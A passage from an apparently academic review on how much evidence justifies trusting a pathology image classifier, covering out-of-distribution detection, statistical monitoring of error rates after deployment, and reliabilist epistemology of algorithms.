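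Training on a wide range of images partly addresses the dog example, because the network probably learns features that distinguish dogs from cats even if the task doesn't require them. However, such a model may do well because it has already seen the supposedly foreign classes during pretraining. Li and colleagues found that AUROC was much higher for models whose pretraining data included the dataset the foreign images came from.

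A general model may be less familiar with the unexpected inputs that arise in a laboratory. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, tested three detectors based on CLIP, a model trained on images with text. They generally did worse than specialised detectors on one of the dataset's simpler tasks. Results from three detectors built on one model can't establish the paper's conclusion that such models inevitably fail on specialised data. CLIP may also be a poor representative of these models, since *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that DINOv2 features beat those of other pretrained models by a large margin, though they also failed in some cases.

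Another response is to predict errors instead of detecting foreign inputs. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of foreign images by using labels that showed which images were foreign. In tests with new classes, this detector typically caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors, because the rest were mistakes on familiar images. It caught a smaller share with altered or adversarial images. They also found that the best monitor for detecting foreign inputs was not always the best for detecting errors.

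In ordinary use, novelty would account for an even smaller share of the errors. If one patch in 1,000 is foreign and the classifier mislabels 3% of familiar patches, then 100,000 patches would produce about 100 errors on foreign patches and 3,000 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of foreign patches would catch about 3% of all errors. The laboratory might still want one, because the classifier's test score already measures errors on familiar patches but not on foreign ones.

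*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that would discard a network's estimate if the network's internal activity lacked the features on which its outputs normally depend, even if the image looked ordinary and the estimate had a high confidence score. An estimate could still be wrong when those features were present.

### When detection can be learned

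Experiments can't show whether some better detector would solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study this mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, approaches the lowest error its class of functions allows as the number of examples grows. The algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions in a given set. They prove that no algorithm can do this for all possible pairs unless its class of functions is trivial.

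Overlap between familiar and foreign inputs is one reason. In an extreme case, foreign patches look exactly like familiar ones. If 10% of patches are foreign, a detector that accepts everything errs 10% of the time. If 90% are foreign, one that rejects everything does equally well. The training data contain only familiar patches, so they look the same in both situations, and the algorithm has to produce the same detector. If that detector flags a share *s* of patches, its error rates in the two situations are

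0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) and 0.1*s* + 0.9(1 − *s*).

These add up to 1, so in one of the situations the detector errs at least half the time, although an error rate of 10% was possible. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on how common foreign inputs are, so not knowing their share isn't the only obstacle.

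Detection can be impossible even when no input could be both familiar and foreign. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a gap might contain foreign inputs or familiar ones that have not turned up yet. Fang and colleagues show that, without overlap between the two kinds of input, detectors built from large enough standard fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital patches meet this condition, so an algorithm could in principle train on nearly every familiar patch and reject all others, but no laboratory could collect that many.

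A more useful restriction is that every foreign input must differ from every familiar one by more than some fixed distance. With enough training examples, almost every new familiar input will lie close to one of them, while a foreign input never will. Under some technical conditions, a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training examples then succeeds. The restriction fits cases such as photographs of street scenes sent to a tissue classifier, but not a new type of tissue that closely resembles a familiar one.

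Another restriction limits the set to finitely many familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single function can perform nearly as well as possible on both the familiar inputs and every kind of foreign input that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in all situations. A laboratory that relies on any of these restrictions must know something about foreign inputs, which it cannot learn from familiar patches.

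Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this theory too pessimistic. They show that several negative results become positive under a weaker definition, which lets the amount of data needed vary from one problem to another. Under this definition, however, a laboratory that doesn't know which problem it faces may not know whether it has collected enough data.

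### Most alarms may be false

A good detector can still raise mostly false alarms if foreign inputs are rare. Suppose one patch in 1,000 is foreign, and a detector flags 95% of foreign patches and 5% of familiar ones. Among 100,000 patches, 100 are foreign and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, about 2%, are correct. The table shows how the result changes when foreign patches become more common.

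| Share of patches that are foreign | Share of patches flagged | Share of alarms that are correct | Share of accepted patches that are foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.9% | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 10 | 14% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 95% | 5% |

AUROC is the same in every row, so the laboratory cannot detect this problem from it. When one patch in 1,000 is foreign, half the alarms will be correct only if the detector flags fewer than one familiar patch in 1,000.

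The detector can still be useful despite its false alarms. In the first row, it reduces the share of foreign patches among those the classifier labels by a factor of almost 20, while sending about one patch in twenty to a pathologist. However, she may get used to false alarms and stop looking carefully. The same error rate would be intolerable in a car that brakes at each alarm.

### Who checks the detector?

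A detector is usually a learned model itself, or depends on the features of one, so relying on it seems to raise the same problem as relying on the original model. A second detector could look for inputs that the first one's evidence does not cover, but it would need evidence of its own, as would every detector added after it.

The laboratory can control only one of a detector's two error rates in advance, the false alarm rate, using the ranking argument from conformal prediction. If it flags only patches that score above the 95th smallest of 99 familiar scores, the chance of a false alarm on a patch exchangeable with the familiar ones is at most 5%, however bad the detector is.

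No such calculation gives the share of foreign patches that the detector will catch. The laboratory can measure that share on slides from a particular hospital or on a particular rare tissue, but the result applies only to those. Expecting similar success with a kind of patch that nobody thought to test is another inductive inference, and the hamsters and mice show how it can go wrong.

The regress is less damaging if the detector and the classifier have different weaknesses. A detector that uses the classifier's own features is likely to miss the foreign inputs that the classifier confuses with familiar ones, as happened with the dogs. Features from a separate pretrained model may avoid some shared failures. Some checks need no learned model. For example, if each image file records its scanner, an ordinary program can reject files from scanners that were not in the test set. The program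 will not detect a new stain, but its specification is short enough for anyone to read.

The laboratory would have to ask a pathologist to examine a random sample of the accepted patches to find out how many are foreign. It can't do that before use begins, and at the rate in the table's first row, she would find about one foreign patch in every 19,000.

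## Can monitoring after deployment carry a guarantee of its own?

Once the laboratory starts using its classifier, a pathologist can label a random sample of the new patches without seeing the classifier's answers, and the laboratory can count the errors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes monitoring as an extension of testing, needed because no test before use can cover every situation. But a monitor checks the data repeatedly, and ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for that.

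### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the laboratory tolerates an error rate of 5%. An ordinary significance test raises an alarm if the classifier makes so many errors that a count at least that high would have at most a 5% chance of occurring at the tolerated rate. If the classifier errs exactly 5% of the time and the laboratory tests a fresh batch of labels each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can be as high as 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. Pooling each month's labels with the earlier ones makes this chance grow more slowly, but a laboratory that kept checking forever would still almost certainly raise a false alarm.

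In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated data with a true average of 0.6. From each sample they calculated a standard lower limit, which should exceed the true average only 10% of the time. The error rate was as expected when they checked each sample once. When they checked repeatedly as the data came in, the share of runs with at least one limit above the true average soon passed 10%.

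The laboratory could divide its 5% among the checks, giving half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. But the tenth check would get only 0.005%, so it would raise an alarm only on overwhelming evidence. Shares that shrink more slowly work better, although in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations the resulting limits were still looser than those from a method based on betting.

### Betting against the classifier

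To test the claim that the error rate is at most 5%, the laboratory starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. It doubles this wealth each time the pathologist finds an error and multiplies it by 18/19, or about 0.947, each time the classifier is right. If the error rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the error rate is lower, the laboratory loses money on average. It raises an alarm if its wealth ever reaches 20.

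If the claim is true, the chance that the laboratory's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This follows from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose 1,000 laboratories have classifiers that err 5% of the time, and each starts with a wealth of 1 and stops betting once it reaches 20. Because the bets are fair, their total wealth averages 1,000 at every moment, so on average no more than 50 of them can have reached 20, however long they play. The laboratory can therefore check its wealth after every label without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

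If the true error rate is 10%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln(18/19) ≈ 0.0207

per label. It has to reach ln 20, or about 3, so the alarm comes after roughly 145 labelled outputs. If the pathologist labels one output in a hundred, some 14,500 patches pass first. About 1,450 of them get a wrong label, 725 more than the laboratory was willing to tolerate.

The size of the bet determines which error rates the laboratory can detect. Doubling the wealth after each error is the best choice if the true rate is 10%, but if the rate is below about 7.2%, the wealth tends to shrink and the alarm may never come. A smaller bet, which multiplies the wealth by 1.2 after an error and by 0.989 otherwise, can detect an error rate of 6% but needs about 3,000 labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a related result for a different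 procedure, whose expected delay is shorter the more the model's average loss has risen.

The bet is fair only if the chance of an error on each patch is at most 5%, whatever happened on earlier patches. Errors cluster on badly stained slides, so a run of patches from one such slide could set off an alarm even if the long-run error rate were 5%. Choosing patches at random from many patients makes a false alarm of this kind less likely.

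Another problem is that a long period of good performance delays the alarm. After 1,000 labels at the tolerated rate, the laboratory's wealth will typically have fallen to less than a ten-millionth. If the error rate then rises to 10%, the alarm will take about 950 more labels instead of 145. The laboratory can avoid this by starting a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every label and raising an alarm when any bettor reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 20,000, false alarms will be at least 20,000 labels apart on average, and the bettor that started when the error rate rose to 10% will need about 480 labels. This guarantee is weaker, because a false alarm will probably happen eventually.

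### Harmful and harmless shifts

A monitor that watches only inputs can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that such alarms can lead to unnecessary retraining. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for a rise in the error rate. They calculate an upper limit on the model's error rate from held-out test cases. They also calculate a lower limit on its average error rate in use, and this limit is valid at every moment. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two limits' chances of being wrong. The cases in use must be independent, but their distribution can change in any way.

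Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. They altered the images in several ways and did 50 runs for each alteration. Only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. In a second experiment, they added fog to photographs and monitored the coverage of prediction sets, with a tolerance of 5 points. Only the thickest fog consistently reduced coverage by more than that.

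Because the method uses the average error rate since monitoring began, earlier good performance can mask a recent rise in errors. If the classifier performs normally for 1,000 labels and its error rate then jumps by 10 points, the average won't have risen by more than a tolerance of 5 points until another 1,000 labels have come in. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version that starts a new test at every case, which avoids this problem.

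*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) scores each labelled case as conformal prediction does and, instead of betting on errors, bets that each new score will rank unusually high among the earlier ones. The bet is fair if the cases are exchangeable. In one version, a score in the highest tenth multiplies the wealth by at least 1.4, and a score in the lowest tenth multiplies it by at most 0.6. The wealth is called a conformal test martingale. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Ville's inequality again limits false alarms.

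An ordinary martingale of this kind can grow after any departure from exchangeability, even one that makes the model's task easier. Prinster and colleagues reweight the earlier cases to match the new mixture of inputs, as conformal prediction does under covariate shift. In a test on survey data about medical spending, they changed the mixture after the 500th of 3,000 cases. Coverage of the model's unweighted prediction intervals rose, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted martingale adapted to the change and did not raise one.

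They also changed the relation between inputs and labels in three datasets, a change that a good monitor should report quickly. The table shows the average number of cases between the change and the alarm over 200 runs, with the chance of a false alarm limited to 1%.

| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
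| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Weighting did not speed up the alarms, so its benefit is avoiding needless ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test was slower partly because it needs extra held-out cases, and it tests only whether coverage has fallen. When Prinster and colleagues instead required an average of 20,000 cases between false alarms, the difference in speed nearly disappeared. WATCH then raised an alarm after 102 to 156 cases, and the version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method that starts a new test at every case did so after 111 to 193. On the bicycle-hire data, the two were practically equal.

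The guarantee for WATCH assumes that the weights are correct. In practice a second learned model estimates them, so an alarm might mean only that this model is poor. The theorem also had to be corrected, because its first four versions left out the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three cases. They say the correction doesn't affect their experiments.

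### Prediction sets that correct themselves

A monitor can also adjust the model's outputs without waiting for an alarm. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) do this for prediction sets. Suppose the target is 90% coverage, so the permitted error rate α is 0.1. At each step *t*, the method builds a set with a working error rate α<sub>*t*</sub>, waits for the correct answer and then updates the rate:

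α<sub>*t*+1</sub> = α<sub>*t*</sub> + γ(α − err<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here err<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

After *T* predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

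(max(α<sub>1</sub>, 1 − α<sub>1</sub>) + γ) / (*T*γ).

If the working rate starts at 0.1, this is 181/*T*, or about 1.8 percentage points after 10,000 predictions. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so it holds even if an opponent chooses them. It works because the working rate can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. When the rate falls below 0, the method returns the set of all possible answers, which can't miss, so the rate goes up again. When it rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate comes down. Since the rate stays within limits, the decreases from misses and the increases from successes must nearly cancel.

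The method can meet its guarantee without being useful. Suppose the step is the same, but a shift is so severe that any set that leaves out some answers leaves out the correct one. Starting from a working rate of 0.1, the method misses 23 times in a row before it first returns every answer. It then settles into a cycle of nine sets that contain every answer and one that misses. Coverage over the cycle is 90%, as promised, but a pathologist would learn nothing from any of the sets.

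With a reasonable model, the method can do much better than this. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much stock prices would fluctuate from day to day. They examined 12 stocks and showed detailed results for four on which a method with a fixed error rate clearly failed. During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, that method's coverage for the mortgage company Fannie Mae fell far below 90%. The adaptive method's coverage, measured over two-year periods, stayed about as close to 90% as would be expected from chance variation.

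When a model predicts stock prices, the correct answer arrives every day. If the laboratory labels one patch in a hundred, it can update the working rate only once every hundred patches, and it would need a million patches to bring the bound down to 1.8 points.

### What can be inferred without labels

Naveed and colleagues note that correct labels are often unavailable during use, so developers watch for changes in inputs and outputs instead. The outputs add no information beyond the inputs, because anyone with the model can calculate one from the other. The question is therefore how much developers can infer about accuracy from the inputs alone.

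Suppose 200 of 1,000 test patches contain tumour. Of those 200, 160 are dark, as are 160 of the 800 without tumour. A classifier that labels only the dark patches as tumour gets 800 of the 1,000 right. After deployment, the share of dark patches rises from 32% to 50%. If the disease has become more common but looks the same, half the new patches contain tumour and the classifier is still right 80% of the time. If the mixture of tissue has changed but half of all dark patches still contain tumour, its accuracy falls to 72%. The inputs are identical in both situations. If the relation between colour and disease has changed as well, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

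Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with full knowledge of the test distribution and the distribution of inputs in use, one can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if further assumptions determine the probability of each label for each input. So no single method can work for every kind of shift.

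Garg and colleagues' own method estimates the error rate from the classifier's confidence. If the classifier mislabels 5% of held-out patches, the laboratory finds the confidence level that 5% of those patches fall below. If 12% of patches in use fall below the same level, the laboratory estimates an error rate of 12%. Across many datasets, Garg and colleagues found these estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, the method fails if a new stain makes the classifier confidently wrong.

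Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present a more recent method, D3M, in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. It compares models that fit the training data about equally well. They train a network whose last layer has a range of plausible weights. For each batch of inputs, they draw several sets of weights and record the highest rate at which any set's answers differ from the network's usual ones. They raise an alarm if this rate is higher than in 90% of familiar batches.

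On the hospital tissue data, D3M detected the change of hospital in 89% of trials with batches of 10 patches, 93% with 20 and 99% with 50. It did worse on a heart disease dataset, where detection rates were 38%, 25% and 69% and varied widely between runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that its results are noisy. The false alarm rate of 10% applies to each check separately, so a laboratory that ran the check every week would expect about five false alarms a year even if nothing changed.

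The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same. If so, and if the true labelling rule is among the models considered, a loss of accuracy implies that some other well-performing model disagrees with the deployed one more than before. The reverse doesn't follow, since the deployed model may be the one that is right. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof of the reverse, but it requires disagreement to rise by at least twice a stated limit on the shift in inputs. Disagreement can't rise by more than that limit, so the condition can't hold for any real shift.

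### A few labels help a lot

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to label the patches that no pathologist has checked, then correct for its mistakes. Suppose that, according to the second model's labels, the classifier errs on 8% of the unchecked patches. On the patches a pathologist has checked, those labels give an error rate of 9%, but the true rate is 12%. The laboratory adds the missing 3 points to the 8% and estimates 11%. This estimate is right on average, however bad the second model is, as long as the checked and unchecked patches come from the same distribution. The method therefore keeps Podkopaev and Ramdas's limit on false alarms. A better second model makes the estimate less variable, so a real problem triggers the alarm sooner.

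Zhang and colleagues tested the method on photographs with gradually increasing noise. Each step supplied one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The test allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. The average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the labelled images, raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm, and its guarantee depends on assumptions about the model's calibration that they call difficult to validate.

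Zhang and colleagues also monitored a small language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200. Its error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when the monitor used labelled answers alone. The alarm came at step 450 on average when the second model was GPT-4.1, a large commercial model, and at step 509 with the weakest second model they tried. Even with GPT-4.1, the small model answered questions for 170 steps after its error rate had passed the limit.

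### Can monitoring replace advance evidence?

A laboratory that installs the classifier with a monitor still needs to test it first, because the classifier can make many errors before the monitor raises an alarm. Suppose the laboratory skips the test and the classifier errs on a third of its patches, as Vadlamani and colleagues' classifier did at one new hospital. If the pathologist labels one patch in a hundred, the doubling bet raises an alarm after about 16 labels. By then the classifier has labelled some 1,600 patches, more than 500 of them wrongly. The laboratory could have found the problem with 16 patches from its archive before any patient depended on the result.

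Most of these monitors also need evidence gathered before use. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare errors in use with errors on a test set, and D3M compares disagreement in use with disagreement on familiar patches. The guarantees mostly limit false alarms. None of them limits how long every harmful change can go unnoticed, because that depends on the size of the change and the supply of labels. One model that Nguyen and colleagues monitored predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, so the labels for patients who survive arrive only after that period.

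Rare disasters are even harder to monitor. An airline could set the odds so that one catastrophic failure would trigger an alarm, but the alarm would come after the crash, and the safe flights before it would provide little evidence about such a low failure rate. The airline could instead count near misses, which are more frequent, but it would then have to assume that they become more common before crashes do.

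The absence of an alarm is also easy to misread. With the doubling bet, an error rate of 7% might never trigger one. Even if the classifier makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen patches, that is evidence only about the period the patches came from. Anyone who keeps using the classifier because the monitor has raised no alarm is therefore making another inductive inference.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that they need only tolerate the errors that occur before an alarm, not believe that the future will resemble the past. A test before use puts no limit on how long a problem lasts, so a classifier that fails after a change of scanner could go on failing for years. A monitor would probably stop it after about 1,600 patches, or 160 if the pathologist labelled one in ten.

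This reply is strongest for sudden, severe failures. When one patch in a hundred is labelled and the doubling bet is used, a classifier with an error rate of 33% makes about 440 more errors before the alarm than the tolerated 5% rate would allow. A classifier with an error rate of 8% makes about 1,600 more, because the alarm takes about 52,500 patches to sound. The laboratory also has to assume that the labels will keep coming, that someone will act on the alarm, and that there are enough pathologists to take over when the classifier is switched off.

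## When does a record of reliability justify believing an output?

Test scores, coverage guarantees and monitors describe how the laboratory's classifier performs over many patches, but a pathologist who reads the label "tumour" on one patch has to decide whether to believe that label. According to reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, so the classifier's record bears on the pathologist's decision. The believer doesn't need to understand the process, just as people could justifiably believe what they saw long before anyone knew how eyes work. This makes the theory attractive for learned models, whose workings almost nobody can follow.

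### Durán's indicators

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) develops computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A reliable system is one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. A preprint, *Beyond transparency* (2025), referred only to a reliable "algorithm", whereas "system" includes the people and practices around the program. Durán uses "reliability" to mean a propensity, which is how often the system would be right over an appropriate range of cases. A good past record is evidence of that propensity but isn't the same thing.

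Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán proposes three groups of indicators of it. Technical indicators include accuracy, careful treatment of data and errors, and the use of methods that have worked before. The Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses, did badly on these. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup if the software failed.

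Scientific indicators concern how the system connects with established knowledge. BenevolentAI, a program that suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, used known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. Social indicators come from debate and replication. Other researchers warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The debate that followed helped establish which patients the suggestion was acceptable for.

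A hospital can check all of these without looking inside a network. Durán thinks that looking inside would often not help. His example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUROC was 0.954, which Durán takes to mean that about 95% of its classifications were correct, although an AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its outputs. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection with research on either. He considers it circular to defend the outputs by pointing to the internal functions that produced them.

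### Do the indicators assume what they should establish?

A critic can object that the indicators presuppose reliability. Developers regard a validation method as good practice because systems that passed it usually worked well afterwards. That is another record of past success, and someone has to show that it extends to the new system. Appeals to experts have the same weakness, because the hospital needs a reason to think these experts can recognise a reliable network.

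Duede (2022) notes in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a physicist may believe a theorem because its author is respected and other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. But these are good reasons only if somebody in the chain has examined the proof itself.

Durán doesn't answer the objection directly, but he says that indicators are provisional, that none settles the matter alone, and that his theory offers no absolute assurance, only the best efforts of fallible people. He compares a learned model to a microscope, which people trust because of the laws of optics, the observer's skill and a scientific community able to judge what observers report. The comparison suggests a reply to the objection, since indicators can support one another when the evidence for each comes from a different source. For example, physicists have tested the laws of optics on much besides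 microscopes. This reply answers anyone who demands certainty, but it means accepting that trust in the indicators is itself inductive.

A reliabilist could add that the pathologist's belief is justified if the classifier is reliable, even if no one has shown that it is. That may be true, but the hospital needs evidence of reliability to choose which software to install.

Durán says that Wu and Zhang would lack justification for believing their face classifier's outputs, however accurate it was. But he describes a reliable system as one that produces true outputs most of the time, and a classifier that was right 95% of the time over an appropriate range of faces would fit that description. If the indicators are only evidence of reliability, a long enough record could make up for missing ones. If they are separate requirements, the theory is no longer just about reliability.

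### Which record counts?

Durán's definition also leaves open which range of cases is appropriate. He thinks some systems are reliable only locally, and cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgement.

Suppose the laboratory tests its classifier on 1,000 patches. The classifier correctly labels 882 of 900 patches from one scanner (98%) and 68 of 100 from another (68%), so it is right on 950 overall (95%). If a new patch comes from the second scanner, the 68% is a better guide to whether its label is correct. The 95% accurately describes the classifier's overall record, but it is that high only because most test patches came from the first scanner. With equal numbers from each, it would have been 83%.

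The same reasoning leads to still narrower groups. Perhaps ten of the 100 patches were badly stained, and the classifier got three of those right. If the new patch is badly stained too, 30% seems more relevant than 68%. But narrower groups contain fewer patches, which makes the estimate of accuracy less precise. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points for 1,000 patches, 14 for 100 and 43 for ten. If the laboratory narrows the group until it contains only the new patch, the classifier's reliability is either 0% or 100%, and the laboratory doesn't know which.

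Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues for a fairly narrow range. He points out that almost every learned model is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. Many possible images are meaningless static, and classifiers can also get realistic ones wrong. In one experiment he cites, a network recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses, and labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. If reliability had to extend to every input, nobody could get a justified belief from such a model, which Buijsman finds implausible.

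Buijsman also describes software that classified people's gender from photographs. It was correct about 99% of the time for white men but only 65.3% of the time for the group it classified least accurately. He thinks it plausible that a user is justified in believing its output about a white man's face, though not about every face. By this reasoning, the 68% is the relevant figure for the second scanner.

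Buijsman argues that believing the classifier about the second scanner's patches is the same process as believing it about the first scanner's, because in both cases the user reads the label and believes it. If we split a process wherever its success rate changes, almost anything can count as reliable. For example, a person who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right, so "using addition to multiply 2 by 2" would be a perfectly reliable process.

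Buijsman instead measures reliability over inputs similar to the one the model was given, and over beliefs with similar content. This range must be reasonably large and chosen without looking at which cases the model gets right. The model's success must also not be accidental. It isn't accidental if, for example, developers trained the model on cases of that kind. Content matters because image classifiers are, for instance, good at recognising teapots but bad at recognising printers. To measure a model's reliability on teapots, Buijsman would count both the images it labels as teapots and the teapots it misses.

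This way of counting can mislead someone who already has an output. Suppose the second scanner's 100 patches divide as follows.

| Classifier's label | Patches with tumour | Patches without tumour |
|---|---|---|
| "Tumour" | 48 | 30 |
| "No tumour" | 2 | 20 |

The label "no tumour" is right 20 times out of 22, or 91%. Buijsman's method also counts in the total the 30 healthy patches that the classifier wrongly labelled "tumour", which lowers the score to 20 out of 52, or 38%. The 38% may be a fair measure of how well the classifier recognises healthy tissue. But a pathologist who has just read "no tumour" knows her patch isn't one of those 30, so the 91% is more relevant to her, provided the mix of patches stays the same.

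Similarity between inputs is even harder to measure. Buijsman mentions formulas that add up the differences between two inputs, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies. But a new stain can change nearly every colour value in a patch without affecting the diagnosis, while a few tumour cells can reverse the diagnosis and change very little of the image. The classifier may also respond to differences that people can't see. To choose a good measure, the laboratory would have to know which differences affect the classifier's accuracy, but it knows this only for the differences it has tested. Buijsman also leaves the question of what makes reliability non-accidental to future work.

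### Strange errors

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, deny that a success rate can fully measure justification, whatever its range. They imagine an oncologist who was right in 950 of 1,000 judgements and a program that was right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Reliabilism seems to favour the program, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs think counting errors leaves out what the errors are like.

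The philosopher Paul Humphreys gives the example of a man called Roger, who is nearly always right about whether a picture shows a cube but occasionally calls a cube something like a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks such a mistake should undermine our confidence in Roger's other judgements about cubes. Neural networks make similar mistakes. One network classified a slightly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, with 99% confidence.

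Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from a change to the input that people either miss or consider irrelevant, and if the answer strikes people as radically wrong once they know the truth. Such errors can occur without an attacker. People allow for ordinary human errors almost without thinking because they make the same kinds themselves, but they have no such background knowledge about a network's errors.

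A reliabilist can reply that the kind of mistake doesn't change how often it happens. Suppose the oncologist and the program judge the same 1,000 patients, and the oncologist makes 50 errors and the program 10, as before. If they never err on the same patient, they disagree about 60 patients, and the program is right about 50 of those, or 83%. If the oncologist also makes all ten of the program's errors, they disagree about 40 patients, and the program is right every time. Someone who knows only the two records should therefore side with the program when the two disagree, though perhaps with much less than 99% confidence.

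An error's strangeness can still matter, because a radical error may do more harm than an ordinary one and is evidence about how the judgement was made. Roger's hippopotamus suggests that he doesn't recognise cubes in the way we supposed, so his record may not extend to new pictures. A reliabilist can accept this, because it is a reason to doubt how far the record extends. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also doubt that yes-or-no diagnoses leave room for radical errors, so their argument applies better to a program that chooses among hundreds of diseases than to the laboratory's classifier or their own chemotherapy example.

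Humphreys suggested that a model should count as reliable only if no input can make its error exceed some fixed limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that nobody could be certain of this from a limited sample of inputs. The rule might also exclude an accurate model with strange errors in favour of a less accurate one with familiar errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends reliabilism against Humphreys's claim that egregious errors count against a system however rare they are.

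### Instruments and experts

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep neural networks, but not by a track record alone. Training can produce many networks that score equally well on tests but behave very differently in use. In some fields, extreme events are also common enough that even a large test set will miss many kinds of them.

Duede asks whether scientists could trust a network as they trust an instrument. A thermometer deserves trust because a physical process connects its reading to the temperature, and scientists don't need a full theory of that process. Galileo, for example, kept improving his telescopes before anyone could adequately explain how lenses work. A computer simulation deserves trust for a different reason, which is that scientists know which equations it solves, how it approximates the solutions and when the approximation is sound. Duede argues that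 a network is like neither, because its output comes from a learned formula rather than a direct physical link to the object, and nobody knows what general principles, if any, the formula follows.

Scientists also cannot trust a network the way they trust an expert, because experts give reasons that other experts can evaluate. Even if a network had reasons, nobody could inspect them. Duede concludes that belief in the reliability of deep learning needs a new kind of justification.

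The contrast with instruments is less sharp than he suggests. A scan physically connects the classifier to the tissue, and a network with fixed weights can be as regular as mercury. The important difference concerns untested cases that fall between tested ones. Someone who has checked a thermometer at 20 and 30 degrees can expect it to work at 25, because mercury expands smoothly. A laboratory that has checked its classifier on two shades of stain has no comparable reason to expect correct labels for a shade in between, unless it knows how the classifier uses colour.

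### What knowledge of the mechanism adds

According to Durán, supporters of transparency hold that a person is justified in believing an output when there is good evidence of how the algorithm arrived at it. LIME, for example, imitates a model's behaviour near one input with a much simpler model. If a program predicts that a patient has flu, LIME might show that sneezing and headache counted in favour of the prediction and a lack of fatigue against it.

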